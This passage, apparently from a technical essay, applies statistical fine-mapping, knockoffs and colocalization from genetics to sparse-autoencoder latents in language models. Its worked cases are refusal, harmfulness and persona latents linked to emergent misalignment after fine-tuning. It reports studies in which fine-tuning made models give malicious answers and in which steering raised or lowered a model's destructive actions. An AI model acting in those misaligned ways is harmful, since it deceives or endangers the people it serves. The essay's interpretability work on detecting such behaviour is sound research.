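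Researchers have combined the two fields in other ways. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, trained networks to predict schizophrenia from genotypes and looked for the variants that most affected the predictions. Different random starting points for training led to different variants in strong LD with each other, so the researchers counted correlated variants as one signal, but they did no fine-mapping. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, used a statistical method for variable selection to choose a network's inputs rather than features inside it.

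### From people and variants to prompts and latents

| In genetics | In a network | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Prompt | Researchers write or choose the prompts |
| Variant | Latent | The list of latents depends on the SAE |
| Genotype: 0, 1 or 2 copies | Strength of the latent on that prompt | Any value from zero up, and usually zero |
| Trait | Score for the behaviour | The model computes it exactly |
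| LD | Co-activation, the correlation between latents across prompts | Latents have no order along a chromosome |
| Functional annotation | Evidence from the model's weights | It mostly covers a latent's direct effects |

Co-activation is as real a problem as LD. *Preliminary results on building graphs from saes* measured it among 131,000 latents at one layer of Gemma 2-27B. For each latent, it fitted a lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to find which other latents still helped to predict it when considered together. Across 30 random samples of text, 57,047 links between latents appeared at least twice and 302 appeared in all 30. Many of the smallest linked groups were near-duplicates, while larger ones shared a theme, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be". The strength of a link was only weakly related to the similarity of the two latents' directions, so researchers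 have to measure co-activation rather than infer it from the SAE.

In the same data, about 134 of the 131,000 latents were active on a token on average, or one in a thousand. In 1,000 randomly chosen token positions, a typical latent would therefore be active about once, far too rarely to estimate its effect. Geneticists have the same problem with rare variants, but a researcher studying a network can avoid it by choosing prompts that activate the latents of interest.

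The model's weights could provide the prior, as the known functions of DNA do in genetics, because a researcher can partly work out from them what a latent does without running any prompts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied the direction that a latent adds to the activations by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores, to find the words that the latent directly promotes. They tested these predictions in Gemma 2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B by ablating latents whose promoted words formed a coherent group. For comparison, they ablated other latents from the same layer that were active at the same position and contributed a vector of similar length. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, ablating the tested latent changed the score of its top word more than ablating the comparison latent did. The comparison favours the tested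 latent, because the word measured is the one it promotes most, but it shows that the weights predict a real effect.

Someone studying refusal could therefore give a higher prior to latents that promote "sorry" or "cannot". This would work best in late layers, because hardly any early-layer latents in Llama 3.1-8B promote a coherent group of words, and early latents affect the output only through later layers. Liu and Deng also calculate how a latent affects what the next attention layer attends to, which could inform a prior for latents that route information. A prior based only on promoted words would not have separated Goel and colleagues' two latents for green, which promote nearly the same words.

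### The procedure

1. Choose a layer and one or more token positions. For refusal, a natural position is the last token before the model's answer.
2. Give each prompt a score for the behaviour. One option is the model's raw score (its logit) for the first word of a refusal minus its logit for the first word of a helpful answer. A continuous score suits SuSiE better than a yes or no, because SuSiE assumes normally distributed noise.
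3. Screen the latents to get a list of manageable length.
4. Scale each remaining latent to variance 1 and fit SuSiE, with L set to about 10 and prior probabilities based on the weights.
5. Report every credible set with its purity and its members' PIPs, including sets too large to point to one latent.

Screening greatly shortens the list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs for Gemma 2-2B with 425,984 latents across 26 layers. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 of these latents differed between a prompt and an altered version of it. That averages 400 to 1,200 per layer, similar to the 1,000 variants in a region that SuSiE handled in simulations.

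But a screen that tests latents one at a time can discard real causes. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Together, the flips determine the outcome, but neither is correlated with it, so the screen would drop both. Also, if a researcher picks latents because they correlate with the score on certain prompts, reusing those prompts in the next step will exaggerate the evidence for those latents. In a study of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the participants to choose one variant from each correlated cluster, because treating those people like the rest in the main test would have violated its assumptions.

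### What more prompts buy

The variables A, B and C could also be latents. Suppose A responds to harmful requests, B to mentions of weapons and C to commands, and only A affects refusal. Most of the harmful requests in the prompt set are about weapons, so A and B have a correlation of 0.95. If A's effect is 0.2 and there are 1,000 prompts, its PIP is 0.87, the same as before.

With n prompts, a true effect b and a correlation r between A and B, A's squared z-score is about nb² and B's is about r²nb². The Bayes factors then favour A over B by about

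exp( n × b² × (1 − r²) / 2 ).

Only the share of A's variation that B does not track, 1 − r², helps to tell them apart. The table gives A's PIP if every z-score equals its expected value.

| Correlation between A and B | 1,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a PIP of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.997 | above 0.999 | about 1,500 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 | about 7,400 |
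| 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | about 74,000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no number is enough |

Prompts cost much less than human participants, so researchers may be able to run enough of them to tell apart two latents with a correlation of 0.99. At a correlation of 1, only the prior can favour one latent. If the weights made A three times as likely as B to be the one that matters, A's PIP would stay at 0.75 however many prompts the researcher ran.

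It is far more efficient to write prompts in which A and B differ. For example, "Which museum has the best collection of medieval swords?" mentions weapons but is harmless, while a request for help getting into a neighbour's email is harmful but doesn't mention weapons. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of 0.99 in the first 1,000 prompts and zero in the new ones, and that each varies as much in the new prompts as in the old. Adding 200 prompts of the old kind would raise A's PIP from 0.60 to 0.61, while adding 200 of the new kind would lower the overall correlation to 0.825 and raise A's PIP above 0.999. Reaching a PIP of 0.95 would take about 70 new prompts, compared with about 6,400 more of the old kind. Even if A and B had been identical on all of the first 1,000 prompts, about 80 of the new kind would be enough to reach 0.95.

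Marks, Rager and colleagues used a dataset in which a person's gender exactly predicted the profession that a classifier had to learn. Data with men and women in both professions can show whether a latent is useful because it represents profession or because it represents gender, which more of the perfectly correlated data cannot.

A researcher who already has many prompts could select the informative ones instead of writing more. Dasgupta and Staerk (2026), in *Prescreen, Then Subsample*, took a similar approach with synthetic genetic data. They used SuSiE to shorten the list of variants, then kept the people with the most extreme genotypes at those variants. Models trained on this subset predicted about as well as models trained on everyone, in less time. However, they were selecting data for prediction, and locating a cause requires a different selection. Prompts on which A and B are both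 very strong do little to separate them, so the researcher would keep the prompts on which A and B differ most.

Separating prompts also have limits. The question about swords may activate latents for history and museums, which could have effects of their own, and A may affect refusal less strongly on unusual prompts than on ordinary ones. If B duplicates A, or the network computes B directly from A, there may be no text that activates one without the other, in which case only editing the activations could separate them.

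### Hidden common causes

In a genetic study, diet or upbringing can affect the trait without appearing in the table of genotypes, but a transformer running on a fixed prompt has no such outside influences. At each token position it has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. The layers after layer 12, for example, receive only the residual stream at each position, so those vectors together determine the model's scores for the next word. Earlier computations, such as detecting a dangerous request, can affect the answer only through those vectors. A regression that included the full residual stream after one layer, at all positions, would therefore omit no common cause.

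Few practical analyses would include the model's whole state. If the table covers only the last token, later attention layers can still bring in information from earlier tokens. If the researcher has screened out a latent that matters, or the SAE never learned it, the regression will attribute its effect to whichever remaining latents correlate with it. Even a complete set of latents omits the reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the SAE misses but the model still uses. If the information in A were in the error and not in any latent, SuSiE would select B with high confidence, just as when A was never recorded. Adjusting the regression for the main components of the error would partly fix this, much as geneticists adjust for ancestry.

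Including everything creates the opposite problem. Candès and colleagues call a variable null if it provides no further information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. In one of their examples, the third variable is the difference between the first two, and the outcome depends on the sum of the first two. Any two of the variables determine the remaining one, so all three count as null even though the outcome depends on them. Much the same is true of the latents at one position. In Gemma 2-2B they are all functions of the same 2,304 numbers, and the other latents plus the error will usually determine any one latent exactly. SuSiE can still choose among them, but only because it assumes that only a few latents have effects and that those effects add up. Even if we knew which latents predict the output, we could not, in general, infer what an edit would do.

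### Non-linearity, noise and copies

The effects of latents often aren't additive. Suppose a model refuses only when a latent for danger and a latent for a request are both active, and each is active on a random half of the prompts. A linear regression gives each an effect of 0.5, which is wrong for every prompt, because activating either latent causes a refusal when the other is on and changes nothing when it is off. Such combinations seem to occur in real models. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) found latents that look like "and" or "or" combinations of latents in the layer before. A linear method would find both causes in the refusal example, but it would find neither if the two latents behaved like the coin flips.

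Noise also has a different meaning in a network. In genetics, the noise term covers the environment, chance and measurement error. A network with fixed weights gives the same logits every time it runs on the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the "noise" is whatever the regression fails to capture, including interactions and missing latents. A better regression therefore leaves less noise. If adding other relevant latents accounts for three-quarters of the remaining variation in the score, the standard errors fall by half, the same reduction as from running four times as many prompts.

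However, errors of this kind don't average out as the number of prompts grows. SuSiE's probabilities move closer to 0 or 1, and if its statistical model is wrong, it can give the wrong latents probabilities near 1. Cui and colleagues found a similar overconfidence in genetics when many small effects were present. Making prompts from templates worsens the overconfidence. If 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 20 templates, and the latents and the unexplained part of the score depend only on the template, the researcher has 20 independent observations, but SuSiE would calculate its standard errors as if there were 1,000.

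Analyzing latents from several layers together causes another difficulty. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* also describes "pass-through" features, which have nearly the same meaning in successive layers and are highly correlated between them. If the table includes both copies of such a feature, the credible set will probably contain both, and SuSiE will treat them as alternative causes of one effect. But the earlier copy may produce the later one, which then affects the output. Genetic variants don't cause each other in this way. With enough data, the regression could even give the earlier copy a coefficient of zero, because it doesn't improve the prediction once the later copy is included, although ablating it would change the output. Using one layer at a time avoids this.

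### Knockoffs and the nearest experiment

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) seems to have come closest to fine-mapping latents. It used knockoffs, which control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those reported. Knockoffs place no restriction on how the latents affect the outcome, so non-linearity is less of a problem than it is for SuSiE, but Candès and colleagues' version requires the joint distribution of the latents. That requirement suits language models fairly well, because researchers can collect activations from as much unlabelled text as they like.

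A knockoff is a synthetic variable that serves as a control for a real one. The researcher generates one for each latent without looking at the outcome, in such a way that exchanging any latents with their knockoffs would leave the joint distribution unchanged. The knockoff of B is thus as strongly correlated with A as B itself is. The researcher then fits a predictive model to the latents and knockoffs together and calculates, for each latent,

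W = importance of the latent − importance of its knockoff.

If B predicts refusal only because it correlates with A, it has no advantage over its knockoff, and its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many null latents have W at or above t. To keep the FDR at or below q, the researcher takes the smallest t for which

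(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports the latents with W at or above t.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 latents at the chosen layer, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The predictive model was a penalized logistic regression. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

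Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. But a latent can carry information and still miss the threshold because there is too little data. Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive. Values for latents that carry no information should fall evenly on either side of zero, so the excess of about 150 positive values suggests that at least that many latents carry information, more than the 129 selected.

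The experiment tested which latents help to predict a human's label for a sentence, but Pythia may not use those latents when it predicts the next word. Enkhbayar edited no activations and acknowledges that a statistical association does not imply causal importance. The FDR guarantee is also limited, because a latent counts as a true finding if it adds information about the label beyond the other 511 in the test. A latent that predicts the label only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 excluded latents is therefore not a false discovery.

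The statistical assumptions are also doubtful. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents followed a joint normal distribution, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. Candès and colleagues found in simulations that the FDR stayed below its target even with badly wrong estimates of the correlations, but those simulations did not involve SAE latents. The experiment also used a single random seed, and because knockoffs are random, another seed could have produced a somewhat different set of selected latents.

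Strong correlation is a harder problem because it forces knockoffs to resemble the originals. If they were exact copies, every W would be zero and the method would find nothing. Enkhbayar used equicorrelated knockoffs, a simple recipe that applies one setting to every latent. For two latents with variance 1 and correlation r above 0.5, the correlation between each latent and its own knockoff is 2r − 1, which is 0.90 when r is 0.95 and 0.98 when r is 0.99. Because all the latents share one setting, a single pair with a correlation of 0.99 among the 512 would push all the knockoffs to a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals.

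Even knockoffs that look very different from the originals can fail. In *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, Spector and Janson (2020) studied normally distributed variables that all have the same correlation with each other. When that correlation is 0.5, the standard recipes produce knockoffs that are uncorrelated with their originals. But the sum of a variable and its knockoff is then the same for every variable, so a model can reconstruct a real variable from its knockoff and one other pair. Spector and Janson prove that, for such variables with correlations of 0.5 or more, almost any measure of importance loses all its power as the data grow. A real cause can even get a strongly negative W. Enkhbayar interprets the latents with the most negative W as misleading patterns, but this reconstruction problem or chance could also have produced those values. Spector and Janson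 developed knockoffs that make reconstruction harder, and in their simulations these often found many more of the real effects when variables were correlated.

### Reporting groups

Even when the data cannot separate two latents, knowing that at least one of them matters is useful. In the Crohn's disease study, Candès and colleagues grouped variants by correlation before testing one representative per group. A grouping fixed in advance can be too coarse where the evidence is strong and too fine where it is weak.

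Bayesian linear programming, which Spector and Janson used on the UK Biobank data, lets the evidence determine the groups. It starts from the posterior distribution of any Bayesian method, such as SuSiE, and a long list of candidate groups, which may overlap. For each group G it takes the probability p that at least one member has an effect. It then selects groups with no members in common so as to maximise the total of

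p / (number of members in G),

while keeping the average of 1 − p over the selected groups at or below the target FDR. Dividing by the size rewards precision, since a correct group of two counts half as much as a correct single latent. Both the total and the limit on errors can be written as simple sums over the candidate groups, so standard optimisation software can search millions of them quickly.

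With 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.95, A has a PIP of 0.87 and the pair {A, B} has a probability of nearly 1. Reporting A alone would give an expected error of 0.13, above the target of 0.05, so the method reports the pair. If the same analysis also found two other latents that were practically certain, the average error with A reported alone would be 0.13/3, or about 0.04. The method would then report A by itself, even though the evidence about A and B would be the same. A researcher who wants each finding to meet the threshold separately can use a stricter version, which requires every group to have a probability of at least 0.95.

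A single search could consider individual latents, clusters of latents that activate together and clusters of latents with similar directions. Bayesian linear programming would then tend to report near-duplicates together and well-separated latents individually. Spector and Janson applied it to an existing SuSiE analysis of four UK Biobank traits, which increased the precision-weighted number of discoveries by 30 to 50% and took less than a minute of extra computing per trait. Its error control assumes that the input probabilities are correct. If SuSiE gave B a PIP above 0.9999 because A was missing from the table, Bayesian linear programming would report B alone.

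## How can one tell whether two behaviours share a feature?

Fine-mapping deals with one trait at a time, but geneticists often need to compare two. In the *FTO* region, for example, they wanted to know whether the variants linked to obesity were the same ones that alter the activity of *IRX3*. Two traits can be associated with the same stretch of DNA because one variant affects both, or because two neighbouring variants each affect a different trait and LD makes the associations look alike. Colocalization methods distinguish these cases.

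The same problem comes up in neural networks. A researcher may find that the same latents predict two behaviours of one model, or that two fine-tuned versions of a model misbehave in similar ways, and want to know whether one feature causes both.

### Five hypotheses

*Bayesian Test for Colocalisation Between Pairs of Genetic Association Studies* (Giambartolomei, Vukcevic and colleagues, 2013) introduced a popular method called coloc. It assumes that each trait has at most one causal variant in the region, that this variant is among those measured, and that the data on the two traits come from separate groups of people with the same pattern of LD. This leaves five possibilities: neither trait has a causal variant in the region, only trait 1 does, only trait 2 does, both do but the variants differ, or the traits share one variant.

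Coloc starts from the same Bayes factors as fine-mapping. Let Xⱼ be variant j's Bayes factor for trait 1 and Yⱼ its Bayes factor for trait 2. The user sets three prior probabilities for each variant: p₁ that it affects only trait 1, p₂ that it affects only trait 2, and p₁₂ that it affects both. To weight a hypothesis, coloc multiplies the prior by the Bayes factor for each way the hypothesis could be true, then adds up the results. The two data sets come from separate groups of people, so their noise is independent, and the Bayes factor for a pair of effects is the product of the Bayes factors for each effect. Dividing a hypothesis's weight by the total of all the weights gives its posterior probability.

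Suppose A and B are the only candidates, p₁ and p₂ are each 1 in 10,000, and p₁₂ is 1 in 100,000. For trait 1, A has a Bayes factor of 1,000,000 and B has a Bayes factor of 100. For trait 2, the values are either the same or swapped. The table shows each weight, with the probability in brackets.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Trait 2 also favours A | Trait 2 favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 1 | 1 (below 0.001) | 1 (below 0.001) |
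| Trait 1 only | p₁ × sum of Xⱼ | 100 (below 0.001) | 100 (0.008) |
| Trait 2 only | p₂ × sum of Yⱼ | 100 (below 0.001) | 100 (0.008) |
| Two different variants | p₁p₂ × sum of XᵢYⱼ, with i and j different | 2 (below 0.001) | 10,000 (0.82) |
| One shared variant | p₁₂ × sum of XⱼYⱼ | 10,000,000 (above 0.999) | 2,000 (0.16) |

In the last column, the data for each trait favour a different candidate by 10,000 to 1, yet a shared cause still has a probability of 0.16 because its prior is much higher. The prior probability that a given variant affects both traits is 1 in 100,000, while the probability that A affects only trait 1 and B only trait 2 is 1 in 100 million.

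A low probability of sharing can mean either that there are two causes or that the data are too weak to decide. The data are too weak if the first three hypotheses have most of the probability. In simulations where the shared variant was missing from the data, Giambartolomei and colleagues found that the probability of sharing tended to fall but the probability of two different variants stayed low.

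They also reanalysed a study of blood fats in more than 100,000 people, which had matched 38 associations to gene activity in the liver by comparing lead variants. Coloc supported 29 of the matches and marked six as probable false positives. For one of the six, the gene *IFT172*, the probability that the association and the gene's activity had different causal variants was above 0.99. The association colocalized with a neighbouring gene, *GCKR*, instead.

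### How much depends on the priors

Giambartolomei and colleagues set p₁₂, the prior probability that a variant affects both traits, to 1 in a million, but the software's default became 1 in 100,000. In *Eliciting priors and relaxing the single causal variant assumption in colocalisation analyses*, Wallace (2020) looked at 25 applied papers from 2018 and found that 22 used the default priors, even though they studied very different pairs of traits. In Wallace's simulations, the default sometimes favoured a shared variant when the two traits had different causal variants, particularly in small samples, and 1 in 200,000 seemed safer.

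The effect of the prior is easy to check, because the Bayes factors stay the same and only the weights need rescaling. In the reversed example, setting p₁₂ to 1 in a million lowers the probability of sharing from 0.16 to 0.02. Setting p₁₂ to 1 in 10,000, so that half of the variants affecting one trait also affect the other, raises the probability to 0.66. When both traits favour A, the probability stays above 0.999 with either prior.

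Separating strongly correlated candidates takes much more data. Suppose A and B from the fine-mapping example, which have a correlation of 0.95, cause trait 1 and trait 2 respectively, with the same effect size as before and 1,000 samples per trait. Even if every z-score equals its expected value, the default priors wrongly give a shared cause a probability of 0.997. Two separate causes become more likely than a shared one at about 3,900 samples per trait, and reach a probability of 0.95 at about 5,400. Identifying the cause of a single trait with that confidence took about 1,500 samples.

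### Several causes, and a test that starts from sharing

When a trait has several causal variants, coloc in effect compares the strongest signals. The strongest signal for the activity of the gene *SYPL2* in the liver clearly differed from the one for LDL cholesterol. After Giambartolomei and colleagues adjusted for that *SYPL2* signal, a weaker one had a probability above 0.9 of matching the cholesterol signal.

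*A more accurate method for colocalisation analysis allowing for multiple causal variants* (Wallace, 2021) combines coloc with SuSiE, which first fine-maps each trait. If SuSiE finds two credible sets for one trait and three for the other, the software runs the five-hypothesis calculation six times, once for each pair of signals. In one simulated example, trait 1 had one causal variant, and trait 2 had the same variant plus a slightly stronger one of its own. Removing the strongest signal stepwise gave a probability above 0.8 that trait 1 shared a cause with each of trait 2's signals. With SuSiE, the probability was above 0.9 for the shared signal and below 0.0001 for the other. If SuSiE finds no credible set for one of the traits, Wallace recommends using the one-variant version.

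The proportional test assumes the opposite, that the traits share their causes, and looks for evidence against it. Suppose A affects trait 1 by 0.2 and trait 2 by 0.1. If A and B have a correlation of 0.95, B has associations of 0.19 and 0.095, so the ratio between the traits is 2 for both variants. If B caused trait 2 instead, the ratio would be 2.1 for A and 1.9 for B. The test finds the single ratio that best fits all the variants, and rejects sharing if the remaining differences are larger than noise would explain.

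This test needs no prior for sharing, but a failure to reject shows only that the data are consistent with a shared variant. Wallace (2013) points out in *Statistical testing of shared genetic control for potentially related traits* that two distinct variants in complete LD would look the same. Choosing the variants from the data under test also causes errors. Patel, Whittaker and Burgess (2024) found in *A frequentist test of proportional colocalization after selecting relevant genetic variants* that a test on the ten variants most associated with each trait could wrongly reject sharing more than 50% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. Their version of the test corrects for this selection.

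The proportional test and coloc can give different results and both be right. If two traits share one causal variant and one of them also has a second causal variant of its own, the proportional test tends to reject sharing while coloc tends to favour it, because the traits share at least one cause but not all of them.

### Why sharing does not show which trait comes first

A shared variant may affect one trait, which then affects the other, or it may affect the two traits by separate routes. Colocalization cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the same variant is associated with both traits in each case. Giambartolomei and colleagues warn that a high probability of sharing is "a measure of correlation, not causality". Near the gene *SORT1*, the cholesterol signal colocalized with the activity of four genes, although the researchers would expect only one gene to be involved in such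 cases.

Finding the direction of causation takes further assumptions or data. Mendelian randomization takes a variant known to affect trait 1 and tests whether trait 2 changes in proportion, but it is valid only if the variant affects trait 2 solely through trait 1. If researchers have measured both traits in the same people, they can also adjust for one of them. Wallace's 2013 paper gives the example of a variant linked to both body mass index and type 2 diabetes. If the variant affects diabetes only through body mass, it should no longer predict diabetes once the regression includes body mass index.

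### Colocalization in a network

To compare two behaviours of one model, a researcher could score each on its own random half of the prompts, then compute two Bayes factors for each latent. To compare one behaviour in two fine-tuned versions, the researcher would use the same SAE for both, because the latents of separately trained SAEs do not match one to one. But fine-tuning may change which latents are active together, which would break the assumption of equal LD.

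Missing latents are a problem here too. If each behaviour depends on a different latent that the SAE never learned, and both latents correlate with B, then B will look like a shared cause.

The default priors do not carry over from genetics either. They make a shared variant 1,000 times as likely as any particular pair of distinct ones. If 10 of 1,000 screened latents matter for each behaviour, and the behaviours share one, the factor is only about 12, and the misleading probability of 0.997 for correlated candidates falls to 0.78. *Variant-specific priors clarify colocalisation analysis* (Pullin and Wallace, 2025) added the option of a separate prior for each variant, which improved coloc's results in simulations. For latents, these priors could come from the model's weights, as in fine-mapping.

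One latent can also cause another, as with pass-through features. Suppose a harmfulness latent activates a refusal latent in a later layer. The refusal latent makes the model decline, while the model's answer to "Could this request cause harm?" depends only on the harmfulness latent. In a layer that contains only the harmfulness latent, the two behaviours share a cause. In a later layer that contains both latents, each behaviour has its own cause, so a colocalization test would identify two different latents even though one activates the other.

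### Harmfulness and refusal

Models that refuse harmful requests usually refuse the ones they would describe as harmful, so a single feature could cause both the refusal and the description. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that there are two features. They examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. These exceptions serve the same purpose as prompts in which A and B differ.

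The correlational part of the study compared activations at two token positions. At the last token of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for refused harmful ones, so they tracked harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests, so they tracked the model's decision to accept or refuse.

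Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so they could not tell from the refusals alone whether the directions do different things. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

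The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the direction moved the answer away from the word a refusing model would tend to produce. The result for the refusal direction is weaker. "No" is a refusal-like word, so the direction could have raised the model's estimate of the harm and still produced "No". Neutral answer options, such as "A" and "B", would avoid this problem.

The angle between the directions is poor evidence that they represent two features. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted two directions to separate harmful from harmless prompts at the same layer, one using the final token and the other using the maximum over all tokens. They were on average 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.3, yet each still detected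 harm well when applied to the other's activations. The angle also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27.

Colocalization could have treated refusal as one trait and the answer to the harm question as the other, and given a probability that different latents drive the two, which an angle cannot provide. It would still have needed the exceptional prompts to separate the candidates.

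Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied how harmfulness leads to refusal in 18 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the version trained to follow instructions. Harmfulness was easiest to read from what the early attention layers add to the activations, while late MLPs did the most to favour refusal words on harmful prompts. Instruction training strengthened this MLP contribution in all 18 pairs but did not consistently make harmfulness easier to read.

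Weng and colleagues then changed the output of earlier attention layers, which shifted the balance between refusal words and compliance words. Resetting later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift, substantially more than resetting later attention outputs did. This is evidence that the signal reaches refusal through the MLPs, although the experiment measured a score for words, not whether the models actually refused. A colocalization test would have found one shared latent or two different ones, depending on the layer, and either result would be consistent with this pathway.

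### Persona latents in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on different faulty data, including insecure code and bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance.

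In the correlational step, the researchers ranked an SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned versions of the model. To test for causation, they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving the answers mostly coherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned versions less misaligned.

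The ranking was useful as a screen but was a poor guide to which latents had the strongest effects. None of the nine latents that rose most was among the ten selected. The toxic persona latent ranked 10th, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models and found no correlation between a latent's rank and its steering effect. In three of the models, it also tested steering with 50 random latents from the 200 that had risen most. At the best strength for each latent, these produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for latents chosen by their descriptions. Most of the latents that rose with misalignment therefore seem to do little to cause it, at least when steered one at a time.

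Even if a latent can produce misalignment, fine-tuning may have produced the misalignment in another way. Vetter and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the latent with the strongest effect on the aligned model did not reliably reduce misalignment in versions fine-tuned on medical, legal and security data.

In colocalization terms, the evidence suggests that the misaligned GPT-4o versions partly share a cause. The rise in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned version from every aligned one. But versions trained on obviously wrong advice also tended to activate latents for sarcasm, those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement, and the version trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern.

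Coloc with SuSiE is designed for such partial overlap. It could have compared two versions signal by signal and estimated the probability that each signal was shared. This comparison would have required a misalignment score for each prompt, and far more than 44 prompts. It would mainly have helped decide which differences between versions to investigate, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had already tested the latents' effects by steering several of the versions.

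Moving directions or activations from one fine-tuned version of a model to another is a more direct test of sharing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that misalignment directions were similar across models trained on advice or general chat, but had low and sometimes negative cosine similarity with those from models trained on code. Ablating a model's own direction reduced its misalignment, while ablating the direction from a version trained on insecure code increased it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment to attention heads and found that three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned version. On fixed responses, activations at those three locations in one version could partly replace those in another, which suggests that the versions share some of the heads' computation as well as their locations.

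## What do ablation and patching show that correlation cannot?

Fine-mapping and colocalization analyze records of what a network does on ordinary prompts. Ablation, patching and steering instead change an activation while the network runs. The prompt, the weights and all earlier computation stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

### Four ways to edit an activation

Each method replaces the activation vector x at a chosen layer with x + Δ, runs the later layers on the result, and compares the output score with the score from an unedited run. The methods differ in how they choose the edit Δ. Suppose a latent has unit direction d, and its strength is 3 on the current prompt, 1 on another prompt, and 0.5 on average over a reference set.

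| Method | Edit Δ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −3d | How much does the output depend on this latent being active? |
| Mean ablation | −2.5d | How much does the output depend on the latent being stronger here than usual? |
| Patching | −2d | How much of the difference between the two prompts' outputs goes through this latent? |
| Steering | +5d, or any chosen multiple | Can more of this direction produce the behaviour? |

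Zero ablation does nothing on prompts where the latent is inactive, while mean ablation adds 0.5d there. Zero is an ordinary value for a latent, because most latents are inactive most of the time. A neuron or an attention head seldom outputs exactly zero, and later layers may rely on its typical value, so researchers often prefer mean ablation for these components. With either method, they can subtract the latent's contribution from the original activation instead of passing on the SAE's reconstruction. This keeps the reconstruction error in place, so the edit changes only that latent's contribution.

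Patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different prompt. For example, the clean prompt could be "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt "The capital of Italy is", with the score defined as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Say the score is 4.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. Say the score is −4.
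3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and token position insert the saved clean activation. Say the score is now 2.

The patch moved the score by 6 out of a possible 8, or 75% of the difference. Because the prompts differ only in the country, we can learn little from the result about how the model processes the word "capital", which appears in both.

Researchers can also patch in reverse, inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how far the score falls. This tests whether the answer depends on the activation, while patching clean into corrupted tests whether the activation is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the corrupted prompt activates neither latent in the model that refuses only when latents for danger and for a request are both active. Restoring the danger latent alone does not bring the refusal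 back, but removing it from the clean run stops the refusal. If either latent were enough by itself, restoring one would bring the refusal back and removing one would change nothing.

Steering adds the same vector regardless of the prompt's own activations, so it can show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour on prompts where that behaviour would not normally occur. The effect can be hard to guess from the direction's apparent meaning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that steering Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, and that vectors for negative emotions reduced them.

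### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Testing every latent separately takes one extra run per latent and prompt. Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. The gradient ∇F(x) contains one number for each number in x, giving the rate at which the output score F changes as that activation changes. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train networks, produces it for a whole layer in a single backward pass. The estimated effect of an edit is then

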